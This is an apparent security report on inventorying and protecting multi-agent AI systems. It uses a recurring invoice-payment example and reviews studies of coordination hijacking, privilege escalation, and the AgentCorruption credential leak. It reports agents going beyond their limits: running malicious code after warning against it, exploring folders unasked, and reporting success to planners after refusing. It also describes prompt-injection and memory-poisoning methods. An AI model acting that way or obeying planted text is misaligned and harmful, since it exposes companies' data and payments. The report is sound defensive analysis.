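The ONS also suggests that some employees are using AI tools on their own, possibly without their employers' knowledge. In mid-2026 it found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. The ONS acknowledges that the two surveys count different things.

### An outage at 2 a.m.

*The Future of Agentic Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes one night in the work of a group of agents. The coalition built the scenario from the practices of several companies and says some of the most advanced companies already work this way. It doesn't name them, so the scenario is better evidence of how such a system could work than of how many exist.

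At 2 a.m. an outage alert starts an on-call agent. The agent reads logs, dashboards and internal documents, creates a Slack channel, and looks up who is on duty in a rota of engineers and agents. It traces the outage to a code change made a few hours earlier. It then messages a remediation agent: "Can you write the code change that would solve this problem for me?" While the remediation agent writes a fix, the on-call agent queries a search agent to find out who owns the code, and the search agent adds those people to the channel. Ten minutes after the alert, the engineer on duty checks her phone and finds a pull request waiting for her approval.

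The paper adds an oversight agent, which watches the others and can stop them.

| Agent | What it can read | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-call | Production logs and dashboards without customers' personal data, internal documents, the duty rota | Creates Slack channels and posts in them |
| Remediation | Source code | Writes code in an isolated environment and submits pull requests, but can't merge them |
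| Search | Shared documents, chats and meeting transcripts from the whole company | Posts answers and adds people to the channel |
| Oversight | The other agents' prompts, logs and memory | Suspends their credentials, isolates them and removes them from the chat |

The on-call agent can't change production systems or code directly, but it can ask a coding agent to write code. An administrator would probably describe it as read-only, while the Coalition concludes that it effectively has write access. The Coalition's conclusion goes slightly too far for this design, because a person still has to merge the change. The on-call agent can, however, put new code in front of an engineer who has just woken up.

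An agent with permission to post in Slack can ask the remediation agent for a code change, though few reviewers would consider that permission dangerous. Companies normally control delegation between programs by deciding which program may call which function. In the Slack channel, any agent that can post can request anything in ordinary English, and the remediation agent interprets the request. Access lists don't specify which agents may ask for a code change. The Coalition regards judging the intent of such requests as an unsolved problem, but it recommends the simpler step of linking every call the remediation agent makes to the chat thread that authorized it.

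If the search agent searches under its own account, anyone in the channel can get a summary of documents they aren't allowed to open. The Coalition wants it to search only what the person or agent asking is allowed to see, so an inventory has to record whose access the search agent uses as well as how much access it has.

### Reviewed once, trusted ever after

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) gives a scenario in which an organization uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid delays, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over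 a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent at work.

The procurement agent's access was too broad from the start, but a better review on the first day would not have caught later changes in how its output was used. Suppose that at first a buyer read each approval before it took effect. Six months later, three other agents act on the approvals directly and the buyer has stopped reading them. The procurement agent's permissions are the same, so reviewing them again would find nothing new. The company would notice the change only if it had recorded who uses the agent's output and reviewed the agent again whenever that list grew.

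### Which records to search

No single system lists all of a company's agents. In the Token Security survey, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), followed by bought-in software with built-in automation (40%) and developers' own workflows (40%). A search therefore has to cover several kinds of records:

1. The identity provider's list of accounts and connected applications. This is the quickest place to start, but it leaves out products that don't use the company login.
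2. OAuth grants and API keys (secret strings that let a program log in) in the mail, file-storage, chat and customer-record systems. For each one, note who created it, which program uses it and when it was last active.
3. The administration screen of every platform on which employees can build agents.
4. Code repositories, build systems and scheduled scripts. Calls to a language model are the giveaway, and definitions of workers will be here too.
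5. The chat platform's list of bots and the channels they belong to. Messages from one bot to another may be the only trace of a link like the one between the on-call and remediation agents.
6. Subscriptions, expense claims and suppliers' release notes. Payments reveal tools that employees bought themselves, while release notes reveal agents that came free with an update.
7. Access logs of the systems that matter most, such as the ledger and the payment system. Work backward from each login to the program behind it. An "employee" who makes 500 queries a minute is not typing them.

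Asking employees which agents they use also helps, provided that they don't expect punishment for answering. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who admitted to uploading company information to an AI app and said that blocking access doesn't work. Such a person will tell the security team about an agent only if there is an approved way to keep using it.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends putting the results in a trusted registry, comparing it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Denying access from the first day would probably disrupt useful work by agents that nobody had registered yet. A company could begin by blocking unlisted agents from payments and only logging what they do in other systems.

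### What to write down for each agent

Each entry needs a named owner. In Zorz, Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the agent should answer for what it does, while the head of security is responsible for its limits. This split is sensible because the security team can't judge whether a purchase was a good idea. In the Aembit survey, 15% of companies don't know who is responsible when an agent does something it shouldn't.

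The entry also names the agent's parent (the person or agent that starts it) and everyone else who may start it. For the remediation agent, that includes anyone who can post in a channel it watches.

An inventory entry should list an agent's tools and credentials together, because a credential often allows more than the tools suggest. An agent may have a tool that only reads the calendar but use an employee's login that can also send mail. The entry should say whether the credential belongs to the agent, an employee or a shared account, and what it permits. Write access deserves the closest look. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which carries the name of the security vendor Netskope, found that agents had write access to email at 40% of organizations and to identity providers at 8%. Write access to identity providers is less common but more worrying, because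 it can allow an agent to create accounts or change what other accounts may do.

Untrusted inputs are anything an outsider can influence, such as attachments, web pages and customer messages. They also include logs, which often record text that outsiders typed, and reports from other agents that have read any of these. The inventory also lists who acts on the agent's output, which was the information missing in the procurement case.

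Finally, the entry lists the agent's lifetime and, separately, the date its credential expires, because an agent no one has used since March can still have a working key in December.

### Why workers need templates and launch events

This kind of entry suits the procurement agent, which exists for months, but the 200 supplier workers in the invoice job exist for only four minutes. If a program scans for running agents once a day at a random time, it has a 4 in 1,440 chance, or about 0.3%, of catching them on the day the job runs. Over twelve monthly jobs, the chance of catching them at least once is about 3%. Hourly scans at random times would raise this to 56%, but if the scans always run on the hour and the job always starts at ten past, they will never find any of the workers. A scan that did catch them would add 200 names to the inventory that would be out of date within four minutes.

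The company should instead keep a template for each kind of worker and record a launch event each time a worker starts. A template contains the fields described above, plus the model, the version of its instructions and the maximum number of workers the planner may start from it. It changes only when somebody edits it, so a person has time to review it. A launch event records which template the worker came from, which agent started it, its task and credential, and when it began and ended. The harness writes this event automatically. The planner shouldn't write it, because a hijacked planner could omit any of these details.

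Launch events also address a concern in the Five Eyes guidance that operators can't always see when agents start sub-agents. The guidance recommends that agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants. The launch event can include both the expiry time and the chain.

Templates work less well when a planner invents new roles during the job, because nobody can describe those roles in advance. In that case the company can write one general template listing every tool that any worker may receive, and the harness can refuse to start a worker with any other tool. The longer that list gets, the less a reviewer can learn from it about what the workers will do.

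### The inventory for the invoice job

Suppose the company has not yet given each worker a credential of its own, which is the subject of a later section. The planner uses the finance manager's login, the 200 supplier workers share a service account, and the payment worker has a separate one. The inventory then has three templates:

| | Planner | Supplier worker | Payment worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
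| Owner | Finance manager | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Parent | Finance manager | Planner | Planner |
| Who may start it | Finance manager | Planner, up to 200 per job | Planner, one per job |
| Tools | Start workers, read their reports | Read attachments, query the ledger | Submit payments |
| Credential | Finance manager's login | Shared account that can read all 200 suppliers' records | Payment account |
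| Untrusted inputs | Reports from 200 workers | One supplier's attachment | Payment details from the planner |
| Who acts on its output | Payment worker | Planner | Bank |
| Lifetime | Until the job ends | Four minutes | Until it has submitted the payments |

A list of non-human accounts would contain two, one that reads attachments and the ledger and one that submits payments. The planner would be missing because it appears in the company's systems only as the finance manager. A reviewer would see two accounts with no permissions in common and would probably approve both. The list would not show that 200 workers share the first account, or that each needs only one supplier's records.

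The list also doesn't show how the two accounts are connected. The inventory has a row for who acts on each agent's output, so a reviewer can follow the connection from the supplier worker to the planner, the payment worker and then the bank.

The launch events add 202 entries a month, one for each agent. The entry for worker 137 shows that the planner started it to check supplier 137 and that it ended four minutes later. If the planner tries to start another worker to "update the supplier's details," that will be the 203rd launch, and none of the three templates will cover it. The harness can refuse to start the worker, and the finance manager can find out why the planner tried to start it.

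## How an attack on one worker reaches the rest

Refusing to start a 203rd worker stops only the attacks that need an extra worker. The harness would not block the false bank account from supplier 137, because it is passed along in messages that the invoice job sends every month, between agents that all have an approved template.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker can reach after taking over one component. A worker's blast radius includes whatever it shares with other agents and whatever they do in response to its reports.

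### Routes through the invoice job

The planner never reads the invoices, so it can't check worker 137's report against the original. When the planner passes the false account number to the payment worker, worker 137 has in effect used the payment worker's greater permissions. In Hardy's story of the compiler, the user dealt directly with the confused deputy, whereas supplier 137 never contacts the payment worker.

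A misled planner can also pass false information to its workers. In the invoice job, the planner writes all 200 tasks before any report comes back, which limits the damage. But suppose the ledger can't handle 200 workers at once, so the company runs them in four batches of 50. If the hijacked worker is in the first batch, the planner writes the other 150 tasks after reading its report. If that report leads the planner to treat changed account numbers as normal this month, those 150 workers may not flag them. A hijacking in the second batch can affect 100 later workers, one in the third can affect 50, and one in the last affects none, so the average across the four batches is 75.

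Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. If the planner keeps notes on each supplier from month to month, a false note from March will mislead the planner in April, long after the worker responsible for it has ended. Because the 200 supplier workers share an account, a hijacked worker can look up the other 199 suppliers without any other agent's help.

### Hijacking the coordination between agents

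In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how often a worker's report could lead a stronger agent to do what an attacker wanted. They distinguish data, the content a job is about, from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, which the system uses to decide what to do next. In an invoice job, for example, the amounts are data and the message "I couldn't open the attachment" is metadata.

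Coordination hijacking is a form of prompt injection, in the broad sense, that targets the planner's choice of which agent acts next. The attacker plants text that looks like metadata. The agent that reads it does nothing harmful itself, but passes on what seems to be a problem with the task. The planner then looks for a way around the problem and calls another agent that can do what the attacker wants. Hijacking a single agent is also prompt injection, but there the attacker usually plants instructions in the data for that agent to carry out with its own tools.

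In the experiments, a user made a harmless request, such as asking to see the contents of a file or web page. The attacker controlled only that file or page. An attack succeeded if the system ran a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. They ran AutoGen in three arrangements: Magentic-One, in which a planner keeps a written list of tasks; Selector, in which a planner works without one; and Round Robin, in which agents take turns in a fixed order. The AutoGen systems had separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, although Crew AI worked only with OpenAI's. The researchers ran each combination 60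 times, with ten runs for each pairing of three versions of the planted text and two wordings of the user's request.

For comparison, they also had the user ask the same systems openly to run the harmful program.

| Model | Refused when the user asked openly | Ran the program when the user asked openly | Ran it after opening the attacker's web page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58% to 90% |
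| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43% to 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14% to 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2% to 60% |

The ranges in the last column cover the different frameworks and arrangements. GPT-4o never ran the program when a user asked for it, but did in most attempts when the request arrived as a problem to solve. Even Round Robin, which has no planner to mislead, ran it in 60% to 100% of attempts, so removing the planner wouldn't have helped. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so a difference of ten percentage points between two systems could easily be chance, but the gap between 0% and 58% is too large for that.

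The paper also gives averages across models of 45% to 64% for this attack. For AutoGen, these averages seem to be swapped with those for local files, because the per-model results for the web page average 67% to 77%. The per-model results are therefore safer to use.

The attack's success depended greatly on its form. When a single web page held both the misleading text and the harmful program, the average success rate against AutoGen fell to about 20%. A screenshot of the attack page worked in roughly 30% of attempts, and a filter that checks only text would miss it because it contains no machine-readable text. A malicious local file almost never worked against MetaGPT (3%), but the web page often did.

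Triedman and colleagues also tried three published templates for injecting instructions into a single agent, which succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. They conclude that coordination hijacking exploits a different weakness. That is probably right, but the comparison is a little unfair because nobody adapted the templates to these systems, whereas a determined attacker would have kept adjusting the wording.

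#### How a system got past its agents' refusals

The comparison tests targeted whole systems rather than single agents, so the evidence that individual agents resisted comes mainly from transcripts. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning that it was dangerous and should not be executed, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but it reported success to the planner, which told the coding agent to run the program.

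A Crew AI planner judged that running the attacker's file might be unsafe and planned to read it safely instead. It created a dummy file to practice on, determined that this wasn't the file the user had requested, then returned to the attacker's file and ran it. In another AutoGen run, the system described a harmless file, then explored the rest of the folder without being asked, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

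A planner treats a refusal much like a timeout or a missing file, as one more failed step. Finding a way around failed steps is most of what makes a planner useful, but it also gives an attacker several attempts. Suppose each agent refuses a harmful task nine times out of ten, and the planner tries five agents before giving up. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

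1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

A refusal on safety grounds should stop the task and go to a person, who can see why the agent refused. If it goes back to the planner as an error message, the planner will try again.

#### Stealing data takes a capable planner

The researchers also tested a longer attack on Crew AI, in which the system had to collect a user's personal information, download a program for sending it, and send it to the attacker. They varied the planner's model and the workers' models separately.

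| Planner | Workers | Data stolen through a local file | Data stolen through a web page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 3% |

The stronger planner usually made the theft more likely, probably because it was better at completing plans with several steps, including an attacker's. The highest figure in the table is for a strong planner with cheap workers, the arrangement that saves companies the most money. That result doesn't hold for the web page, so choosing models on this basis would be a mistake.

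#### Newer models and other ways of spreading

All four models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. A model's resistance to malicious users is little evidence of how it will treat a false report from another agent. In the Cornell tests, GPT-4o resisted harmful orders from users but failed against coordination hijacking. So the problem may remain in newer models, even though GPT-5.4 completed few of the harmful tasks that Hagag and colleagues set.

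The frameworks also had few protections and, unlike the invoice job, included an agent that could execute code. Triedman and colleagues left testing defenses to future work. Their success rates therefore describe largely unprotected systems in 2025 and aren't a reliable estimate of a company's own risk.

Some attacks spread by copying themselves. The Cornell researchers summarize work by Lee and Tiwari in which planted text told each agent to repeat it to the next, and systems running GPT-4o took harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues built a similar attack for a simulated company email system with a language model attached to every mailbox. Their text spread from mailbox to mailbox and extracted confidential data. The results depended on the model and on how it retrieved old emails.

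Cohen and colleagues could stop the spread with a filter that compared each new email with earlier ones in the chain, because a copy resembles its source. The filter would not help in the invoice job, because worker 137 describes the new bank account in its own words and the planner rewords that description for the payment worker, so there is no repeated text to find.

### A definition of privilege escalation

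Privilege escalation is an older term for gaining permissions one was never given. On a shared computer, a user may open another user's files (horizontal escalation) or gain an administrator's powers (vertical escalation). On a phone, an app without access to the user's location may get the settings app to reveal it, which makes the settings app a confused deputy. Two apps can also collude, with one reading a password and the other sending it over the internet.

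In January 2026, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, gave a definition that covers both single agents and multi-agent systems. In their model, an agent takes in its context and whatever has just arrived, and it produces a reply and a set of actions. An action is one of two things:

(a, t, args): agent a calls tool t with the arguments args

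(a₁, a₂, msg): agent a₁ sends agent a₂ the message msg

A round of work begins with a user's query q and ends when no agent produces any further actions. Write T(q) for the smallest set of actions needed to do what the user wanted. An agent escalates its privileges if it produces an action τ outside that set:

τ ∉ T(q)

An action includes the arguments passed to the tool, so a payment to supplier 137's real account belongs to T(q), but a payment of the same amount to the attacker's account does not. The payment worker uses the same tool with the same permission for both, so a review of permissions would not reveal the difference.

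Messages count as actions too, so Worker 137 escalates its privileges when it sends the false report, well before anyone submits a payment. The planner does so when it passes on the account number. Software that checks only tool calls could not detect the attack until the last step.

Nobody has a copy of T(q). Ji and colleagues define it with an oracle, which means they assume the right answer is available somewhere, but they acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so whether a payment to a new account belongs to T(q) depends on whether supplier 137 really did, and the agents have no record that shows this.

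The definition is also so strict that Anthropic's early planner, which started 50 workers for simple questions, would count as escalating its privileges dozens of times without any attacker. The paper avoids this by assuming that agents exceed the minimum only when hostile input prompts them to. That assumption suits a study of attacks, but a company has to deal with agents that take unnecessary actions on their own.

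#### Five ways in

The model has five kinds of events, three in which something reaches an agent and two in which an agent acts. Ji and colleagues derive one class of attack from each kind, so their list is complete within the model.

| Class of attack | How it could occur in the invoice job |
| --- | --- |
| A malicious user gives instructions directly | An employee with access to the planner asks it to pay an invoice that nobody approved |
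| A tool returns planted text | A worker opens supplier 137's attachment |
| An agent retrieves planted text from a database | Someone has altered the company's guide to reconciling invoices |
| One agent instructs another to misuse its permissions | The planner passes the false account number to the payment worker |
| An untrusted agent misuses its own tools | A bought-in agent for converting currencies also reads ledger records it doesn't need |

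A single attack can use several of these classes in sequence. The false bank account enters through a tool's result and then passes between agents in their messages. Blocking malicious users therefore addresses only one row of the table and leaves open the route from the mailbox to the payments.

To test existing defenses, the researchers imagined a smart home in which guests may leave messages but only owners may open the front door. A guest's planted message could still get the agent to open the door, even when the agent used SecAlign, a method that trains models to resist injected instructions. The researchers also broke IsolateGPT, whose design resembles a planner with workers that hold one tool each. In that case, the attacker planted text in a database that the system consulted, and the attack worked even though the tools were kept apart.

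Researchers have demonstrated confused-deputy attacks between agents, and their defense, which checks actions against fixed rules, blocked every attack in their benchmarks. But their model doesn't include credentials, so it can't describe what happens after a thief copies an agent's credential and uses it from another computer, which requires no further action by any agent. In October 2026, security researchers showed how much a thief can do this way.

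### One public agent and everything beside it

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running AI agents on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of the agent-security vendor Zenity, published an attack on it called *AgentCorruption*. According to Cornelißen (2026), anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region (a group of Amazon's data centers).

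Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which kept its files and memory separate from those of other agents. A service inside the machine issued temporary credentials for the agent's role, a set of permissions that a program can take on. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with standard tools and prompted it to reveal those credentials. The attack worked with either of two quite different tools. Zenity concluded that the "isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level."

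The credentials also worked outside AgentCore. Once the researchers had them on their own computer, they could use them without going through the agent, so its instructions and any refusals by its model no longer mattered. The researchers were limited only by the role's permissions, which in AWS's default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region.

| What the default role allowed | What the researchers reached |
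| --- | --- |
| Listing log groups | The names of all agents in the region and the identifiers of their memory stores |
| Downloading any container image (the package from which an agent runs) | Every agent's source code and anything else packed with it |
| Calling any agent | Internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| Listing users, sessions and events | Private conversations between other agents and their users |
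| Creating and deleting events | Other agents' conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Reading stored secrets | Keys for the outside services that agents connect to |

An internal agent that had never read outside text was as exposed as the public one because the two had the same permissions. Separate virtual machines couldn't prevent this. No planner was involved, and no agent misled another.

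The access to memory could do the most lasting damage. The researchers wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that made those agents take instructions from a source the researchers controlled. Stolen credentials of this kind expire within hours, but even if the company cancelled them sooner, the false memories would stay until someone found them. Meanwhile, employees would keep talking to what looked like a trusted company agent.

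#### Nine months from report to publication

Zenity told AWS about the leaking credentials on December 25, 2025, and about the broad role on January 12, 2026. AWS made its first change on February 14, 51 days after the first report, when it moved AgentCore to a newer version of the service that issues credentials. The newer version makes credentials harder to extract. AWS then told Zenity that it was working on the underlying cause, and in April it closed the first report as "informative."

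The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on June 22. By September 29, AWS had narrowed it so that it could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or open AWS's store of secrets, and had reduced the scope of several other permissions. Zenity doesn't know when AWS made the change, so the role stayed broad for somewhere between 161 and 260 days after the report.

AWS denies that this was a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told two news outlets the research showed "expected and documented behavior." AWS is partly right, since the role worked as its permissions specified and customers could have written a narrower one. But few customers would expect a chatbot on their website to have permission to read an internal agent's conversations. AWS later changed the default, evidently because it also considered it too broad.

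Cornelißen considers only the first step new, in which a sentence in a chat is enough to get the credentials. Cloud engineers have known the rest of the pattern for years, so AgentCorruption supports the view that agents mostly inherit old risks. If the public agent's role had been limited to its own resources, the agent would still have leaked its credentials, but the thief could have harmed only that agent.

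Zenity has an interest in alarming results, but other researchers found much the same thing. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported that a role that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically could access other agents' memory. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, also from a security vendor, describes a toolkit role with access to container images, memory and running agents across a whole account.

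Google's AI platform has had a problem similar to Amazon's. In *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported that someone with a single edit permission could create a rogue agent there, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in its project. Companies probably group agents into accounts or projects for convenience or billing, but the grouping may also determine how many agents an attacker can reach after compromising one.

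A narrower default also may not change existing roles, so a company that set up agents before September should check the role each one uses.

### A flaw in the toolkit

The other disclosure concerned AWS's Python toolkit for Code Interpreter, the AgentCore sandbox (an isolated environment) in which an agent can run programs, for example to analyze a spreadsheet. The toolkit has a function that installs extra software packages in the sandbox. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security vendor BeyondTrust, found that this function didn't check package names carefully enough. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) explains that someone who could influence the name could make the sandbox run their own commands.

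An agent often takes package names from material it has read. If a document mentions a package that supposedly opens an unusual file format, a helpful agent may try to install it. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to do anything that looks dangerous, since installing a package is an ordinary programming step.

AWS released a corrected version, 1.6.1, in April 2026, but Garcia found a way around the new check. In July, AWS fixed the bypass with version 1.18.1, which treats the package name strictly as text. The report led to two entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-12530 and CVE-2026-16796, each rated 7.3 out of 10 for severity on one common scale and 8.4 on its successor. BeyondTrust published the finding in September.

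Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, also reports that the flaws could expose AWS credentials if the customer had attached a role to Code Interpreter. An attacker in the sandbox could then take the role's temporary credentials and do whatever the role allowed. If no role was attached, the attacker could still run commands in the sandbox but got no AWS credentials from it. "The sandbox held as it is designed to do," said Mitch Ashley, an industry commentator whom Smith quotes. Ashley is right that nobody broke out of the sandbox, but an attacker could steal valid credentials inside it without breaking out.

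BeyondTrust has also described a different attack, in which someone who already holds one particular AWS permission can read the credentials of any AgentCore role. This attack bypasses the agent and its model, so the agent's instructions could not prevent it. It also applies to AgentCore's code and browser environments, because they receive credentials in the same way as the agents.

The toolkit flaw doesn't fit the model of Ji and colleagues, who assume that tools come from a trusted toolkit. AWS had no bad intentions, but its toolkit still gave attackers a way in. In a swarm, every worker built with the flawed version has the flaw, so 200 workers are open to the same attack at once. AWS can publish a corrected version, but each customer has to install it, and a worker template that specifies an old version will keep producing vulnerable workers every month.

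### What the invoice credentials would open

The supplier workers don't install packages, and nobody outside the company can chat with them, but an attacker might still obtain one of the job's credentials through some other flaw. The inventory shows what an attacker could do with each one.

| Agent | What an attacker can do through its tools | What an attacker can do with a copy of its credential |
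| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier worker | Look up any of the 200 suppliers and send the planner a false report | Read the same records from another computer |
| Planner | Set tasks for workers and send payment details to the payment worker | Use everything the finance manager's login opens |
| Payment worker | Submit payments | Submit payments without involving the planner |

The planner's credential is probably the most dangerous of the three, because the planner uses the finance manager's login, which may open payroll, contracts and email, none of which the invoice job needs. An administrator who judged the planner by its tools would miss the risk to payroll.

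A worker's short life gives limited protection if the key it used remains valid. Worker 137 ends after four minutes, and the attacker can then no longer send the planner another report. But the shared account still exists, and if its key stays valid until the next monthly run, an attacker who copied the key has about 30 days to use it.

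## Issuing credentials to short-lived workers

The supplier workers share a key that stays valid for 30 days because the company issued it to an account that exists all year. A credential issued to worker 137 alone could expire within minutes and open only one supplier's records. Giving each worker its own credential takes more work, because the company needs 200 of them at once, for programs that didn't exist a minute earlier, and the ledger has to recognize every one.

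Most ways of issuing credentials to short-lived workers build on OAuth. A program asks an authorization server for an access token, then presents the token to the system it wants to use, such as a ledger. The token has a scope, which lists what its holder may do, and an expiry time. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, including someone who stole them.

The company has five ways to give worker 137 access to the ledger:

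| Method | What a thief gains by copying the credential | Whom the ledger's log names | What it costs to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on the manager's token | Everything her login opens, until the token expires | The manager | Almost nothing |
| Share one service account | All 200 suppliers' records, until someone changes the key | The account | One key to store and replace |
| Give each worker its own identity | Nothing, unless the thief also gets the worker's private key | Worker 137 | An identity service, plus rules in the ledger for workers it has never seen |
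| Exchange tokens at each step | Supplier 137's records for a few minutes | The manager, the planner and worker 137 | An authorization server that must respond before any worker can start |
| Use a token that any holder can narrow | Supplier 137's records for a few minutes | Whatever names the holders added, without proof | A ledger that can check such tokens |

### Passing on the manager's token

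The finance manager logs in, and the harness copies her token to the planner and all the workers. Nobody has to install anything, but 202 programs now hold a token that may open payroll. The ledger records all 2,000 calls as hers, so stopping a single worker is no easier than with a shared account.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) warns against a similar practice, in which a tool passes the token it received from an agent on to other services. An attacker who finds the token in a log file or crash report can use it to start a new transaction. The draft collects best practices from engineers at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies, several of which sell identity software.

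For agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) forbids this kind of forwarding. A program must name its target server when it requests a token. That server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not forward the tokens it receives. An attacker who takes over the mailbox server therefore can't use the tokens that workers send there to access the ledger.

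These rules don't distinguish between workers. The ledger accepts a ledger token from any worker, so a planner could copy one token to 200 workers and all of them could use it. Under the rules, programs also send their tokens as bearer tokens, and authorization is optional. A tool server that runs on the same computer as the agent should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A program usually inherits these settings from the program that started it, so workers can get the planner's credentials by default.

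The scope of an MCP token can also grow. When a server refuses a call because the token doesn't cover it, the server should reply with the scope the call needs. A program acting for a user should then request a new token with that scope added to everything it asked for before. This works well when a person can decline the request. But a hijacked worker could learn from each refusal what to ask for next, and only the authorization server could stop it. The rules let a program acting on its own behalf give up instead of requesting a wider token, and a harness should make every worker give up at the first refusal.

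### Sharing one service account

Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains why companies keep sharing accounts among agents. The employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials in the systems it will use. Companies therefore issue one credential for all their agents and can no longer tell which agent did what. Carleton is describing agents that may last for months, and requesting credentials individually is even less practical for 200 workers that last four minutes each. He works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and doesn't represent the company's position.

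The shared credential is often a fixed API key. Kasselman and colleagues consider such keys unsuitable for agents because they work for anyone who has them, don't identify who is using them, last a long time and are hard to replace. Companies tend to put off replacing a key because they have to update every program that uses it at about the same time.

A shared account is fine when all the workers need the same harmless data, such as a public price list, but not when they need access to the ledger.

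### Giving each worker its own identity

With SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, a worker can get a credential without involving an administrator. When the worker starts, an identity service checks facts about it, such as its software package and the machine it runs on. If the facts match the company's rules, the service issues a private key and a short-lived certificate containing a name such as spiffe://company.example/invoices/worker-137. The service automatically replaces both before the certificate expires.

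The worker uses the key to prove that the certificate belongs to it, and the key never crosses the network. A thief who copies only the certificate therefore cannot impersonate the worker. The same idea can protect access tokens. A sender-constrained token is bound to a key and works only for a program that can prove it holds that key.

Workers commonly provide the proof with mutual TLS or DPoP. With mutual TLS, the worker and the ledger exchange certificates when they connect, and the ledger checks that the worker's certificate matches the token. This fails if a proxy between them ends the worker's connection and opens its own, because the ledger then receives the proxy's certificate. With DPoP, the worker signs a short statement for each request, and the proxy forwards both to the ledger.

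One of SPIFFE's three credential formats is a bearer token, which anyone who copies it can use, so a company that installs SPIFFE should check which format its workers use. Tying a credential to a worker's key doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the worker through a malicious invoice, because the worker will use its own key on the attacker's behalf.

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend keeping every credential away from the model, so that planted text can't cause the model to reveal one. The harness can add the credential after the model has written its request. The company also has to stop the agent's tools from fetching credentials, because Zenity's researchers obtained credentials from AgentCore through an agent's tools.

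SPIFFE identifies running programs, but a worker isn't always a separate program. If the harness runs all 200 workers inside one process, the identity service issues one identity for all of them. To identify workers separately, the company would have to run each one in its own container or have the harness confirm each worker's identity to the service.

Identifying worker 137 doesn't determine which records it may read. The ledger also needs an access rule for it, and giving each supplier worker its own rule would mean writing 2,400 rules a year. A single rule for all supplier workers would let each of them read all 200 suppliers' records. Separate identities would still improve the log, but they wouldn't reduce the number of records a compromised worker could expose.

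Carleton proposes that the platform running the agents sign a statement of each agent's identity and properties, such as its role. An administrator decides once which properties grant which permissions, so new agents need no registration. If the statement for worker 137 included its supplier number, one rule could let each of the 2,400 workers read the records of the supplier in its statement. But the ledger would still receive no information that the worker was acting for the finance manager, because Carleton leaves acting on a user's behalf to other standards.

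### Exchanging tokens at each step

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which shows whose authority it wants to use. It can also send an actor token, which shows who will use that authority, and request a scope and a destination. The server checks the request and issues a new token.

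The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token looks like the manager's own, so the log is no more informative than if she had handed over her login. A delegation token names the manager in its "sub" field and the program acting for her in its "act" field. One "act" field can contain another, so the token can record a whole delegation chain.

In the invoice job, the authority to read the ledger would change as follows:

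| | Manager's login | Planner's token | Worker 137's token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts for | Herself | The manager | The manager |
| Recorded actors | None | The planner | Worker 137, started by the planner |
| Where it works | All her systems | The authorization server only | The ledger only |
| Scope | Ledger, payroll, contracts, email | Pass on read access to the orders and payments of suppliers 1–200 | Read the orders and payments of supplier 137 |
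| Valid for | Her working day | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

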